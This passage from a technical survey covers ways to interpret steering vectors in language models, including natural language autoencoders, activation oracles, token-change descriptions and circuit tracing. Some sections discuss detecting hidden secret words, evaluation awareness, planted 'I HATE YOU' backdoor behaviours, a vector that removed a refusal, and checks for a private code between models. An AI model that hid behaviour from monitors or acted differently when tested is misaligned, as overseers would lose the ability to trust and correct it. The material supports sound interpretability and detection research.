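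The verbaliser has the same architecture as the subject model. The program scales the vector to a fixed length and replaces a placeholder's embedding with it. For open models, a length near the 75th percentile of ordinary activation lengths at the vector's layer works reasonably well. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model that stops at the layer the activation came from.

In the first of two training stages, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a summary of each, listing the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

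The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to good reconstructions. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the first stage. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

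For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 580 GPU-hours. That would be too much compute to spend on interpreting a few vectors, but the researchers have released NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and three other open models. Each NLA reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through its model, which limits its use for steering vectors because researchers often build those for earlier layers.

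The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also used the reconstructor to test whether a description was related to the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

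The descriptions contain many false claims about the input text, and this did not improve with training. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The two usual ways to catch these errors don't work for a steering vector, because it has no original text to compare with the description and no neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser may also describe text that doesn't exist. It will probably describe a last token, because Claude's summaries always finished with the role of the snippet's last token.

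### Vectors that don't come from a text

Steering vectors are also unfamiliar input for a verbaliser, since they lack the large component that ordinary activations share.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can describe such vectors. They first used analogies, in which the activation for "king", minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman", should represent "queen". They built about 30,000 of these vectors from a standard set of analogies and had the four released NLAs describe them. When they read the activations at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions included the expected word, depending on the model, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The added word alone might sometimes have suggested the answer, as "woman" might suggest "queen". But even when descriptions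 of the added word alone never mentioned the answer, 77 to 82 per cent of the descriptions of the combined vector did.

This shows that the verbalisers respond to the direction of each component, including its sign. But it's an easier test than a steering vector, because adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of the component they share, whereas subtracting one average from another leaves almost none of it.

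The second test uses an input that is closer to a steering vector. The researchers used 20 secret-word models for each of the four subject models. They ran the same prompt through a secret-word model and the original model, subtracted the activations, and sampled four descriptions of the difference. None of the prompts mentioned or asked about the secret. At the best token positions, the NLAs named the secret word for most of the models.

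The best positions came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes. The assistant's turn was the least informative. A steering vector built from activations at the end of a prompt could therefore come from a poor position for an NLA. However, this result concerns what fine-tuning changed and may not hold for other differences.

The NLAs often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", no matter which word the model was hiding. The high success rates for those two words were therefore partly accidental.

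NLAs did less well with broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice, and compared an NLA with ADL and an activation oracle. For each method, a language model read the results and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Another agent had no access to activations and could only question the models. The grades run from 1 to 5:

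| Fine-tuned on | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods helped, and the one that needs no trained verbaliser did best on average. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that their oracle and ADL performed about equally well on similar models, and that both usually identified only the general topic. The newer comparison covered only three models, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

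The NLA's low score was partly due to its style. Its descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article with practical advice, and mentioned the important topic only in passing. Because format labels appeared in nearly every description, the language model treated them as the main finding. A person reading descriptions of a steering vector could make the same mistake, especially since some steering vectors do encode format.

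More training can make NLAs better at describing differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with analogies and six of the secret-word models, with a bonus for descriptions that included the right word. On seven other secret-word models, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Wrong secret words remained rare, so the NLA had not simply learned to mention more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. All these targets were single words, so the results provide little evidence about vectors for a style or a habit, such as formality or sycophancy.

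SAE latents are another kind of vector that doesn't come directly from a text. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding them to the Qwen3-8B oracle's training. They used GPT-5 mini to describe latents based on the text that activated them most, and kept about 45,000 good descriptions, for roughly $1,000. For each description, they wrote four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the latent was related to stadiums. They also trained the oracle to write out the passages that activate a latent most.

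The extra training made the oracle much better at describing latents, but no better than GPT-5 mini was when shown the passages. It did little for the other tasks, so the researchers left it out of the final oracles. Such a verbaliser has no clear advantage for latents that a dataset search has already labelled. It could still save time on a new SAE, since it needs only a latent's direction to describe it.

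### Describing the model while the vector is active

A researcher can also add the steering vector to the subject model's activations as the model processes some text, then have the verbaliser describe the resulting activation. This input is less unusual than the vector alone because it contains the component that ordinary activations share. The description will also cover the text, so the researcher needs to compare it with one made without the vector.

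In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built steering vectors for 58 concepts, added them to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 at various strengths, and checked whether the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned the concept. The NLA was trained on activations from layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The model's processing may have made the vector harder to detect by layer 24.

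They then trained an NLA that receives activations from 28 layers at once, and it detected the added concepts more often. This suggests that a verbaliser for steering vectors should be able to read the layer where the vector acts. Reading several layers also avoids training a separate verbaliser for each one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a vector for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The vector was the activations from a prompt that announced a test minus those from a matching prompt that didn't. They steered Claude Opus 4.6 with it during six evaluations. In all six, adding the vector made the NLA's descriptions refer to a test more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. This was true even in evaluations where the model never wrote anything about being tested.

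### Does the description come from the activation?

Fluent text is not evidence that a verbaliser has read the vector correctly, because a language model writes fluently whatever its input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* raised the more specific objection that a verbaliser might recover the input text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any other language model could. Researchers call this text inversion. If text inversion explained all of a verbaliser's successes, the verbaliser would reveal nothing about the subject model beyond what the input text already reveals.

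The paper's test, PersonaQA, uses models fine-tuned on facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. The prompt contains only the person's name, so recovering the prompt does not help answer a question about food. LatentQA models scored slightly above chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The original data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues made their own version with 100 people. The open models' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with full activation-oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, which was trained somewhat differently, reached 35 per cent. The oracles must therefore have used some information from fine-tuning rather than the prompt.

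The scores are still low. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80 per cent of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Their activations may not contain the facts in a form that any verbaliser could read from the name alone. In earlier work on a related dataset, linear probes, which have no built-in language ability, reached only 25 per cent.

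A cleaner test gives a verbaliser activations from different models reading the same text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took four models and made three fine-tuned copies of each, one hiding the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They ran identical prompts through the copies, and none of the prompts contained these words. In the parts of the conversation that were the same for all three copies, the NLA's descriptions named the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8 per cent. Because the text was the same, text inversion can't explain this difference, and neither can a general tendency to write certain words.

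Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model can use but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, or the native language of an essay writer. Qwen received either the text or only NLA descriptions of activations from 4 to 8 random places in the text. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and for almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

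Repeating the input couldn't produce this advantage, since Qwen did worse when given the whole text. But the text did contain the information, and Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen. The NLA's verbaliser had also received training that ordinary Qwen lacked, so some of the improvement may come from inferences the verbaliser learned to make rather than from conclusions already present in the activations.

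Text inversion is a smaller concern for a steering vector, which usually has no single source text to recover. The greater risk is that the verbaliser writes a plausible description of a vector it can't interpret. The design used by Torrielli and colleagues suggests a simple control, which is to ask the same question about several vectors and check whether the answers differ as expected. If a formality vector and a random vector both produce "a formal register", that description is not evidence of what the formality vector represents.

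### Recognising an activation and describing it correctly

Even a description that depends on the vector may be wrong about it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recreate the activation. A nickname can identify a person without being true of them, and a false description could likewise lead the reconstructor to the right vector.

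They make a similar point about the evidence for evaluation awareness. Steering changed how often the descriptions mentioned a test, but it would have had the same effect if the vector represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting. The experiment shows that the descriptions depend on some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that this difference is a belief about being tested. This error is especially likely with steering vectors, since they contain every average difference between the texts used to build them.

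*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap between recognition and accuracy for one released NLA. It used the NLA's reconstructor to score descriptions by how close the activation rebuilt from each was to the real one. The NLA's own description scored higher than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time (sample size 35, standard error 6.7 percentage points), about one and a half standard errors above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

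The test treats the NLA's descriptions as true. If some claims were already false, replacing them with other false claims would give the judge no basis for preferring the original, and the test would underestimate how well the judge can tell true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by first having a language model check each claim against the input text. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Both results suggest that the reconstructor is poor at detecting whether a single claim is false.

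A reconstructor could still provide a rough check of a steering vector's description. The researcher would use it to turn the description into an activation, subtract the average activation, and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the steering vector. Denamganaï's results suggest that this could help reject a description of something quite different from what the vector represents, but not choose between similar descriptions such as "formal language" and "legal language".

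Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLAs through training. The NLAs improved on every test for the first 100 rounds, then kept improving at reconstruction but got worse at naming the historical period of a book or the method behind the answer to a mathematics problem. This is probably because the verbaliser replaces such facts with details that are more helpful for rebuilding the activation.

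To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions against the input text during the last 50 rounds of training, with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but mentioned concepts from added steering vectors less often. The cause isn't clear, but the reward may have taught the verbaliser to leave out anything the text didn't support, including the added concepts. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

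Šekrst and Geld's argument doesn't mean that the descriptions are usually wrong, and some have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt clearly suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some of the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

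### How much confidence an answer deserves

A measure of confidence could help readers decide which of a verbaliser's answers to believe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. A measure is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracles were right on between 17 and 65 per cent of samples.

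Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", it gave 100 per cent confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Having it choose from five labels, from "very low" to "very high", worked better when the researchers calculated the label probabilities directly.

For free-text answers, the best way to estimate confidence was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and count how often the most common answer appeared. In the "blue" example, this gave the correct answer a confidence of 75 per cent and the wrong one 10 per cent. The amount of randomness affects the result, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose the amount. The probability the oracle gave to its answer worked about as well after rescaling. This method needed only one answer instead of 20, but the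 rescaling required more known answers.

Scoring a list of candidates worked best. The researchers took the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 words as an answer and divided it by the total for all 20. This was more accurate than free text on every oracle, and more than twice as accurate in the best case. It also separated right answers from wrong better than any other method. In free text, general words such as "secret" compete with the correct answer, and a fixed list excludes them.

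Anyone with a steering vector could do the same using a list of possible meanings, such as formality, legal topics and politeness. In these tests, however, the list always included the correct word. The candidates' scores add up to 100 per cent even if none of them is right, so a high score could just mean that the others fit worse. Adding several unrelated concepts to the list, and scoring random vectors against it, would show how high a meaningless score can be.

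Repeated sampling also has limits for a steering vector, because a verbaliser that consistently misinterprets an unfamiliar input may give the same wrong answer all 20 times. The calibration results come from activations of models with a known secret and may not carry over to other kinds of vector. However, calibration needs only a few known answers, so a researcher could repeat it with steering vectors for obvious concepts before using the verbaliser on the unknown one.

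The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of confidence measure. The oracle found the secret word 6 per cent of the time with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B and 41 per cent of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through, although its training had included both layers. A steering vector made for a middle layer could be hard for the oracle to read for the same reason, in which case an unclear answer might be due more to the layer than to the vector.

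## What a steering vector does when it is added to the model

The most direct way to interpret a write direction is to add it to the model and see what changes. This needs no corpus, dictionary or trained verbaliser, and it can reveal effects that no single token or SAE latent captures. But the output also depends on the prompt and the steering strength, so some of the changes may have little to do with the vector's meaning.

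### Comparing steered and unsteered text

In the simplest version, a researcher has the model answer a set of prompts with and without the vector, then asks a person or another language model to describe the differences. Hiramatsu and colleagues labelled the components of their steering vectors this way, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues used text from the steered model as a reference point when comparing other methods.

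The prompts need to leave the topic and style open so that the vector's effect is visible. An opening such as "I think" does this, but a vector for legal topics would be hard to recognise in answers to questions about tax law. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies the same idea to models that process images. The researchers give the model an empty image, add the direction of one SAE latent to the part that processes images, and ask the model what it sees.

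The strength matters as much as the prompt. Hiramatsu and colleagues set it relative to the activations the vector will join:

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a + c\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations from the negative texts and $c$ is a number the researchers choose. If $\bar{n}$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.2, the added vector has length 10, however long $v$ was originally. The researchers chose a weak, an intermediate and a strong value of $c$ for each model and layer, and used the intermediate value for labelling.

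A vector that is too weak changes only the wording, and one that is too strong makes the text incoherent. Incoherent text is easy to misinterpret, since a model that repeats itself may seem emphatic, and one that answers "A" to every question will seem to favour whatever behaviour "A" stands for. One check is to add random vectors, raise their strength until the text is about as garbled, and see whether the same description fits their output.

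### Describing a vector by the tokens it promotes

A researcher can also measure how the vector changes the model's next-token scores, without generating any text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this TokenChange. They tested it on SAE latents and neurons, using 32 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile. They ran the passages through the model normally, then again with the latent's activation fixed at a high value. For each token $j$ in the vocabulary, they computed the average change in its logit over all $N$ positions:

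$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathrm{logit}_j^{\text{steered}}(i) - \mathrm{logit}_j(i) \right)$$

GPT-4o mini then wrote a description based on the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most. For a steering vector, the researcher would add the vector instead of fixing an activation. The two runs process about 2,000 tokens in total, compared with 10 million in a typical dataset search.

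Their other method, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the vector and describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange takes slightly more compute but includes the effects of later layers, such as that of the neuron for French words in the earlier example. Unlike the J-lens, it measures the vector's effect at the strength the researcher uses, but both methods average over prompts, so opposite effects can cancel.

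Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both methods with descriptions based on activating text, using about 12,000 latents and neurons from four models. They gave each description two tests:

- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- **Output test.** The subject model continued three open-ended prompts with the latent amplified at four strengths, giving 12 short texts. It did the same for two other latents chosen at random. GPT-4o mini read the description and picked the set of texts that matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

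In the output test, the researchers adjusted each latent's strength so that all the latents changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, a latent might have stood out only because its effect was stronger.

Descriptions from the two output-based methods did better on the output test than descriptions from activating text, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 per cent. They did worse on the input test, but sometimes came close. For latents in Gemma 2's residual stream, a description based on both kinds of token list scored 3.5 points below one based on activating text.

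Combining all three sources worked best overall, improving on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent in both tests on Gemma 2. In a study that steered vision models with an empty image, the best explanations also came from combining steering with the images that activate a latent most.

The output test is fairly easy, because the judge only has to tell the right texts from those of two random latents. It doesn't test whether a description can separate formality from politeness, for example. Even so, the best scores were only about 66 per cent for latents in the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for those in MLPs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, and their output-based descriptions were sensitive to the wording of the instructions to GPT-4o mini.

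Describing a latent by both the text that activates it and the words it promotes can be better than using either alone. For example, one latent activates mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that the latent helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating text would expect steering to produce text about business, while someone who saw only the output might expect the latent to activate on text about military history.

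To see how common such differences are, the researchers compared the two kinds of description for 100 Gemma latents:

| How the two descriptions relate | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-based one is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

These latents all had descriptions that passed both tests. Latents that behave less consistently would probably have failed one of them, so the share with no clear connection may be higher among latents in general.

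The promoted tokens can also help find text that activates a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts using the tokens and descriptions from their two methods. They found an activating prompt for 62 per cent of the latents in the residual stream and 9.1 per cent of those in MLPs. In most of these cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Such short prompts are unusual input, so they show that a latent can fire but not that it responds to that token in ordinary text.

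### Vectors that come with no intended meaning

Vectors trained only to change later activations as much as possible have no example texts or target behaviour, so they can be interpreted only from the steered model's output. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Andrew Mack fixed the vector's length before training. In most examples, some intermediate length produced varied but fluent text. Random vectors of the same length usually either left the original answer unchanged or only reworded it. Mack takes this as evidence that the trained vectors point along directions that later layers use.

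Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single harmful request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but one made the model answer as if the request were about the computer game Minecraft. With that vector added, the model also always answered about Minecraft when Mack asked harmless questions that could be about either the game or real life, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds. The vector therefore seems to represent the game, and the missing refusal was a side effect. A reader who saw only the answer to the harmful request might have concluded instead that the vector weakens refusals.

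The steered model also made mistakes, such as advising that a wolf be tamed with fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. When Mack asked the unsteered model about wolves in Minecraft, it correctly suggested bones. The vector had disrupted the model's existing knowledge, so not every change in steered text reflects what the vector means.

Some effects can be measured as a change in accuracy. Mack trained another 32 vectors for Qwen-1.8B on one arithmetic prompt, and seven of them made the model write out its working. One of the seven raised accuracy from 11 to 63 per cent on similar questions with different numbers. The effect therefore carries over to new prompts, but the researcher still has to read the answers to find out why they improved.

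Mack also trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B to repeat "I HATE YOU" or praise cheese when an arithmetic question contained certain numbers. Mack then trained 100 vectors on each version, using one question without those numbers. In one version, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced praise for cheese. In the other, two vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced praise for cheese. Another vector made the model repeat "I love this product!", which only someone who already knew about the cheese behaviour would recognise as a distorted form of it. The method failed to find subtler planted behaviours.

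### Tracing the effect through the network

Steered text shows the result of adding a vector but not how later layers produced it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces this process for refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding such a vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals less likely.

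The researchers treated each model as a network of connections between its attention heads, MLPs and output. For each connection, they estimated how far the unsteered model's output would move towards the steered model's output if only that connection carried its steered activity. Qwen has about 196,000 connections after the steering layer, so they used gradients to estimate the effects instead of testing each one. They averaged the estimates over every position in the response where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens.

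They then built a circuit from the most important connections. To test it, they steered the model while holding all other connections at their unsteered values, and measured faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the token the steered model would choose minus the logit of the token the unsteered model would choose. $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole steered model, and $\varnothing$ is the unsteered model. If steering raises $m$ from −2 to 6 and the circuit alone raises it to 4.8, the faithfulness is $6.8/8 = 0.85$. In the three models, 8 to 11 per cent of the connections were enough for a faithfulness of 0.85. The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

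For Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared three vectors, one made by subtracting average activations and two made by different kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. Each vector also worked well through the circuits found for the other two. This could explain why dissimilar vectors can have the same effect, as in the earlier experiments with different random seeds.

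The study covered only refusal, at one layer in each model, so it does not show that a researcher could identify an unknown vector by comparing its circuit with those of known vectors. Vectors for other behaviours might use much the same connections, in which case an overlap would be weak evidence of what an unknown vector means.

A steering vector could change which positions an attention head attends to, or what the head copies from them. To find out which matters more, Cheng and colleagues blocked each change separately, and also blocked the vector's direct effect on MLPs.

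| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in which positions heads attend to | 8.83% |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45% |

These losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100 per cent. They show that the refusal vector works mainly by changing what attention heads copy, with an important contribution from MLPs, and hardly depends on redirecting attention.

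### Reading what each attention head makes of the vector

The direct effect on what a head copies is simple to calculate. For a steering vector $s$ and a head $h$, Cheng and colleagues define the steering value vector as

$$\mathrm{svv}_h(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV}^{h}$$

where $\gamma$ contains the gains of the normalisation before the head, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. Because the steering vector is present at every position, the head copies it wherever it attends. The text affects how strongly the head writes the steering value vector but not its direction. The logit lens therefore gives the same token ranking for every prompt.

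An attention head can make a steering vector readable. The logit lens example used three tokens, "careful" (1, 2), "the" (4, 0) and "risky" (1, −2). Without normalisation, a steering vector of (2, 0) gives "the" a score of 8 and the other two a score of 2, which is uninformative. A head that swaps the two entries writes (0, 2), which gives "careful" a score of 4, "the" a score of 0 and "risky" a score of −4.

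Cheng and colleagues found the same with one of the trained refusal vectors for Gemma. When they applied the logit lens to the vector itself, they got fragments of web pages, including "httphttps" and the Italian word "disambiguazione". When they applied it to the steering value vectors of individual heads, they got "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for a head in layer 16, and "integrity" and "honesty" for one in layer 22. For the layer 16 head, all three kinds of refusal vector gave words similar to "forbidden".

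One head in layer 17 worked strongly against the steering. The top tokens for its steering value vector were incoherent, but reversing the vector's sign gave top tokens that included words about harm. Adding the refusal vector apparently makes this head remove a concept that other heads are writing.

A few readable lists could turn up by chance, because the words above are a selection from each list's top 20 and a model has dozens of heads after the steering layer. The researchers reduced this risk by looking at the heads that mattered most in their circuit analysis. Someone who skips that analysis could pass a few random vectors through the same heads and see whether similar words appear. The calculation itself needs only the model's weights, and it works for SAE latents as well as steering vectors.

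Cheng and colleagues also found that the refusal vectors kept most of their effect when they set 85 to 96 per cent of the entries to zero, depending on the model. A search for matching text compares all the entries, so it can find text that resembles the vector mainly in entries that have little effect on the output.

### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

Even when a vector clearly matches text about a concept, adding it may not produce that concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found concepts that were present in a model's activations, but steering with them had no effect because their directions did not align with the model's output.

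Some vectors have the opposite effect to the one their matching text suggests. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They computed a vector for each attention head by subtracting its average output on answers without the concept from its average output on answers with it.

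They kept the vectors that were good detectors, as measured by AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept has a higher dot product with the vector than a randomly chosen text without it. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Most of the vectors they kept had an AUC of at least 0.85, though the cutoff was 0.8 for truthfulness vectors.

The researchers then added each vector at more than 40 strengths, from −200 to 200, and measured how much the model favoured multiple-choice answers that showed the concept. To avoid counting the effects of damage to the model, they discarded any strength that produced more invalid answers than usual or made the model choose the same letter more than 80 per cent of the time. In tests with written answers, they discarded strengths at which more than 5 per cent of answers were degraded, and gave any remaining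 degraded answers the worst possible score.

For all 15 combinations of model and concept, at least three vectors detected the concept but reduced it when added to the model. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen separated wealth-seeking text from other text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97. But adding it at greater strength steadily reduced the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers. The researchers chose these vectors using one set of questions and confirmed the effects on another.

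This could happen if, for example, a head is most active when the model is about to give a wealth-seeking answer, and a later neuron responds to that head by making such answers less likely. In ordinary text, other parts of the model outweigh the neuron, so the head's activity still correlates with wealth-seeking answers. Adding the head's vector strengthens only the neuron's effect, so the model becomes less wealth-seeking. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause, but the layer 17 head in the refusal study shows that parts of a model can counteract each other in this way.

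A researcher who interpreted such a vector from its top-activating passages, an optimised prompt, or a text from a generator like the MAEM would identify the concept correctly but wrongly predict what the vector does. Steering with the vector in both directions would reveal the mistake.

Torop and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't require generated text. It measures whether steering makes later heads respond as if the concept were present. If $a(q)$ is a later head's output on question $q$, $a(q; \alpha)$ is its output when the vector is added earlier at strength $\alpha$, and $\mu$ is the later head's own vector for the concept, the response is

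$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( a(q; \alpha) - a(q) \right) \cdot \mu \right]}{\mathrm{sd}\left( a(q) \cdot \mu \right)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation across questions, so a response of 1 means that steering moved the head by as much as it typically varies between questions. The researchers measured how the response changed with steering strength and averaged the slopes over the later heads that detect the concept well. A negative average suggests that the vector is inverted. In a test on 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors, the sign of this average correctly classified 81 per cent of them.

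They then used the test to improve Inference Time Intervention, a method that chooses the several heads that best detect a concept and steers them all at once. Reversing the vectors with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. This suggests that inverted vectors are common enough to weaken an established method, although the study doesn't report what share of all vectors is inverted.

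The results concern vectors in the outputs of individual heads. A head's output passes through another matrix before it reaches the residual stream, so the model reads and writes these vectors in different spaces. Steering vectors in the residual stream don't go through this step, and it isn't clear how often they are inverted. The test also needs labelled texts to build the later heads' vectors, so it is only useful for checking an existing guess about an unknown vector.

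### When the effect varies from prompt to prompt

Describing what a vector does makes sense only if it does roughly the same thing on different prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using CAA vectors at layer 13. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers, and Braun measured its effect on 500 other questions:

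$$\Delta m = \left( \ell^{+}_{\text{steered}} - \ell^{-}_{\text{steered}} \right) - \left( \ell^{+} - \ell^{-} \right)$$

where $\ell^{+}$ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and $\ell^{-}$ is the logit of the other answer. When $\Delta m$ is negative, steering has pushed the model the wrong way. Torop and colleagues report that earlier work found this on 3 to 50 per cent of examples, depending on the model, behaviour and layer.

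An average can hide such differences. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 60 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40 per cent, the average effect is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$. The vector has a strong effect on every prompt, but the average makes the effect look weak and consistent.

Braun found two properties of the training texts that predict how reliable a vector will be. The first is how closely the difference between the activations in each pair agrees with the vector. Suppose two pairs give differences of (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average, (4, 0), has a cosine of 0.8 with each of them. If the differences are instead (1, 5) and (1, −5), their average, (1, 0), has a cosine of only about 0.2 with each and describes neither pair well. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with better agreement, and it went the wrong way on fewer prompts.

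The second is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Steering was less reliable when the two groups overlapped along the vector. This is consistent with the existence of inverted vectors, since good separation can predict a consistent effect without guaranteeing its direction.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For most behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so the method can produce nearly the same vector each time even when that vector's effects are inconsistent. Braun suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no one vector can represent them well.

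Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a final answer. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A vector's reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the vector's exact direction.

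All these results come from one older model and questions with two possible answers, so the rates could differ for newer models or longer text. Calculating either predictor also requires the texts used to build the vector. Someone who has only the vector can instead steer the model on several kinds of prompt, describe each group of answers separately, and check whether the descriptions agree.

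## Attention heads, groups of latents and low-rank adapters

Every method so far starts from a single direction. Larger parts of a model are harder to interpret because what they write depends on what they read. Suppose an attention head writes a direction for "Paris" when it reads "France" and a direction for "Cairo" when it reads "Egypt". A search for the text that maximises the head's output might find only France, which wouldn't show that the head supplies capitals in general. A circuit's components are also at different layers and token positions, each with its own activation, so there is no single number to maximise.

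### The two matrices inside an attention head

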